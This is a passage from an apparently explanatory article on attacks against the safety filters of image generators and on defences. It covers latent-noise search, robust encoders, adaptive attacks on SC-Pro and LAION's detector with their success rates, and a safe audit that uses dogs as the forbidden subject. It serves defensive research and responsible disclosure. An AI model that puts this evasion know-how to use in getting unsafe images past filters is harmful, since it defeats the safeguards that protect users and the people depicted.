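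Defenders could also train on images found by latent search. In Song, Kushman and colleagues' GAN experiments, classifiers trained on pixel attacks were no better at resisting latent search, which suggests that the type of training example matters. People would have to check the new images first, because if a search has removed the unsafe content and the developer still labels the image "unsafe", the filter will learn to block harmless pictures.

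### Why a robust encoder doesn't stop latent search

Adversarial training might also make the generator's autoencoder safer. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes training the encoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE to give similar latents to an image and its attacked version. The training also penalized changes to the latents of clean images, so that the encoder would still work with the existing diffusion model.

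The new encoder was much less sensitive to altered input images. One test used PhotoGuard, which adds a faint pattern to a picture to spoil later edits. The FID between edits of protected and unprotected pictures, which is lower when the two sets are more similar, was 221.1 with the ordinary encoder and 68.42 with the new one. This is a disadvantage for artists who rely on such protection. Lee and colleagues also found that the encoder resisted Nightshade, a method of corrupting a model's training images.

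However, they left the decoder unchanged to keep it compatible with the diffusion model, so a latent supplied directly still produces exactly the same picture. Ordinary text-to-image generation doesn't use the encoder, and LTA uses it only to find a starting point. The new encoder could help a service that accepts reference images, where the attacker controls the encoder's input, but it doesn't prevent a search over the final latent or the initial noise.

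Building a robust decoder would be a different project, and it would help only where the defender controls the decoder. People who run a model locally could keep using the old decoder.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look strong because existing attacks weren't designed for it. Attackers who know how it works can search for images that get past both the defence and the filter, which researchers call an adaptive attack. The second attack on Defense-GAN, which succeeded 45% of the time, was an early example.

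Park and colleagues tested SC-Pro against an adaptive attack, in which they changed SneakyPrompt to look for prompts that kept working when the inputs varied, as they do during SC-Pro's checks. The share of images that got past SC-Pro rose from 18.3% to 59.8%. SC-Pro still helped, because 93.1% of the new prompts got past the filter without it. The attack was slow, taking seven days on one V100 to find 200 prompts, or about 50 minutes each.

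With a similar change, MMA-Diffusion's attack on image editing got only 1.6% of its images past SC-Pro. This is poor evidence for the defence, because the adaptive attack mostly failed even without SC-Pro. Only 6.6% of its images got past the filter alone, compared with 80.3% for the original attack.

LAION's detector caught 28.2% of attacked unsafe images when the attacker knew only the embedding model, and none when the attacker also knew the small classifier on top of it.

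Croce and colleagues describe several ways to check that an attack is strong enough. With a large enough pixel change, the attack should defeat the model completely, and running it for longer should make little difference. An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't. If it does worse, that would suggest that the model's useful gradients are hidden but the model is no harder to fool. Their own tests of robust CLIP passed these checks.

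A similar check would work for latent search. If a search can't get past a detector even with no limit on how much the noise can change, the search is probably broken, because some noise must produce a harmless picture.

### A safe audit

An auditor can test most of these defences without explicit images by treating dogs as the forbidden subject. For a filter like Stable Diffusion's, the auditor replaces the stored concepts with descriptions of dogs and sets new thresholds. For a filter that follows a written policy, such as LlavaGuard, the auditor writes a policy that prohibits dogs. The rest of the system stays the same.

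The audit needs several groups of pictures, each tested with the defence on and off.

| Pictures | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Dogs, without a search | How often the filter misses dogs anyway |
| Other subjects, without a search | How many permitted pictures the system blocks |
| Dogs, after random changes to the noise | How much evasion happens by chance |
| Dogs, after a search that ignores the defence | Protection against existing methods |
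| Dogs, after a search that accounts for the defence | Protection against a prepared attacker |

The random changes should be as large as those the search makes. About 300 pictures in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%. Detecting smaller differences would take many more pictures.

The people labeling the images have to do so without knowing the filter's decision or which group an image belongs to. Leng and colleagues' comparison is a good model. Their two annotators worked separately, agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.786), and then discussed the images they disagreed on. They also judged whether images were damaged, and agreed on 89.6% of them. An audit could therefore let labelers choose between "dog", "no dog" and "unrecognizable", and count only the first as a successful evasion.

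The auditor should send the results to the filter's maintainer before publishing them. The report should include the generator and filter versions, the attacker's assumed access, the success rate in each group and the number of permitted pictures blocked. To reproduce the result, the maintainer also needs the code and some of the noise arrays, which the auditor can share privately. The public version can describe the weakness and the success rates without including a working tool. These precautions matter even for a filter that local users can switch off, because a hosted service may use the same one.

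The maintainer then has to run a smaller internal test, with trained reviewers, to find out whether the weakness also affects the real categories. The test should use sexual images of adults that the company already holds lawfully. Nobody should generate sexual images of children for such a test, and in many countries doing so is a crime whatever the purpose.
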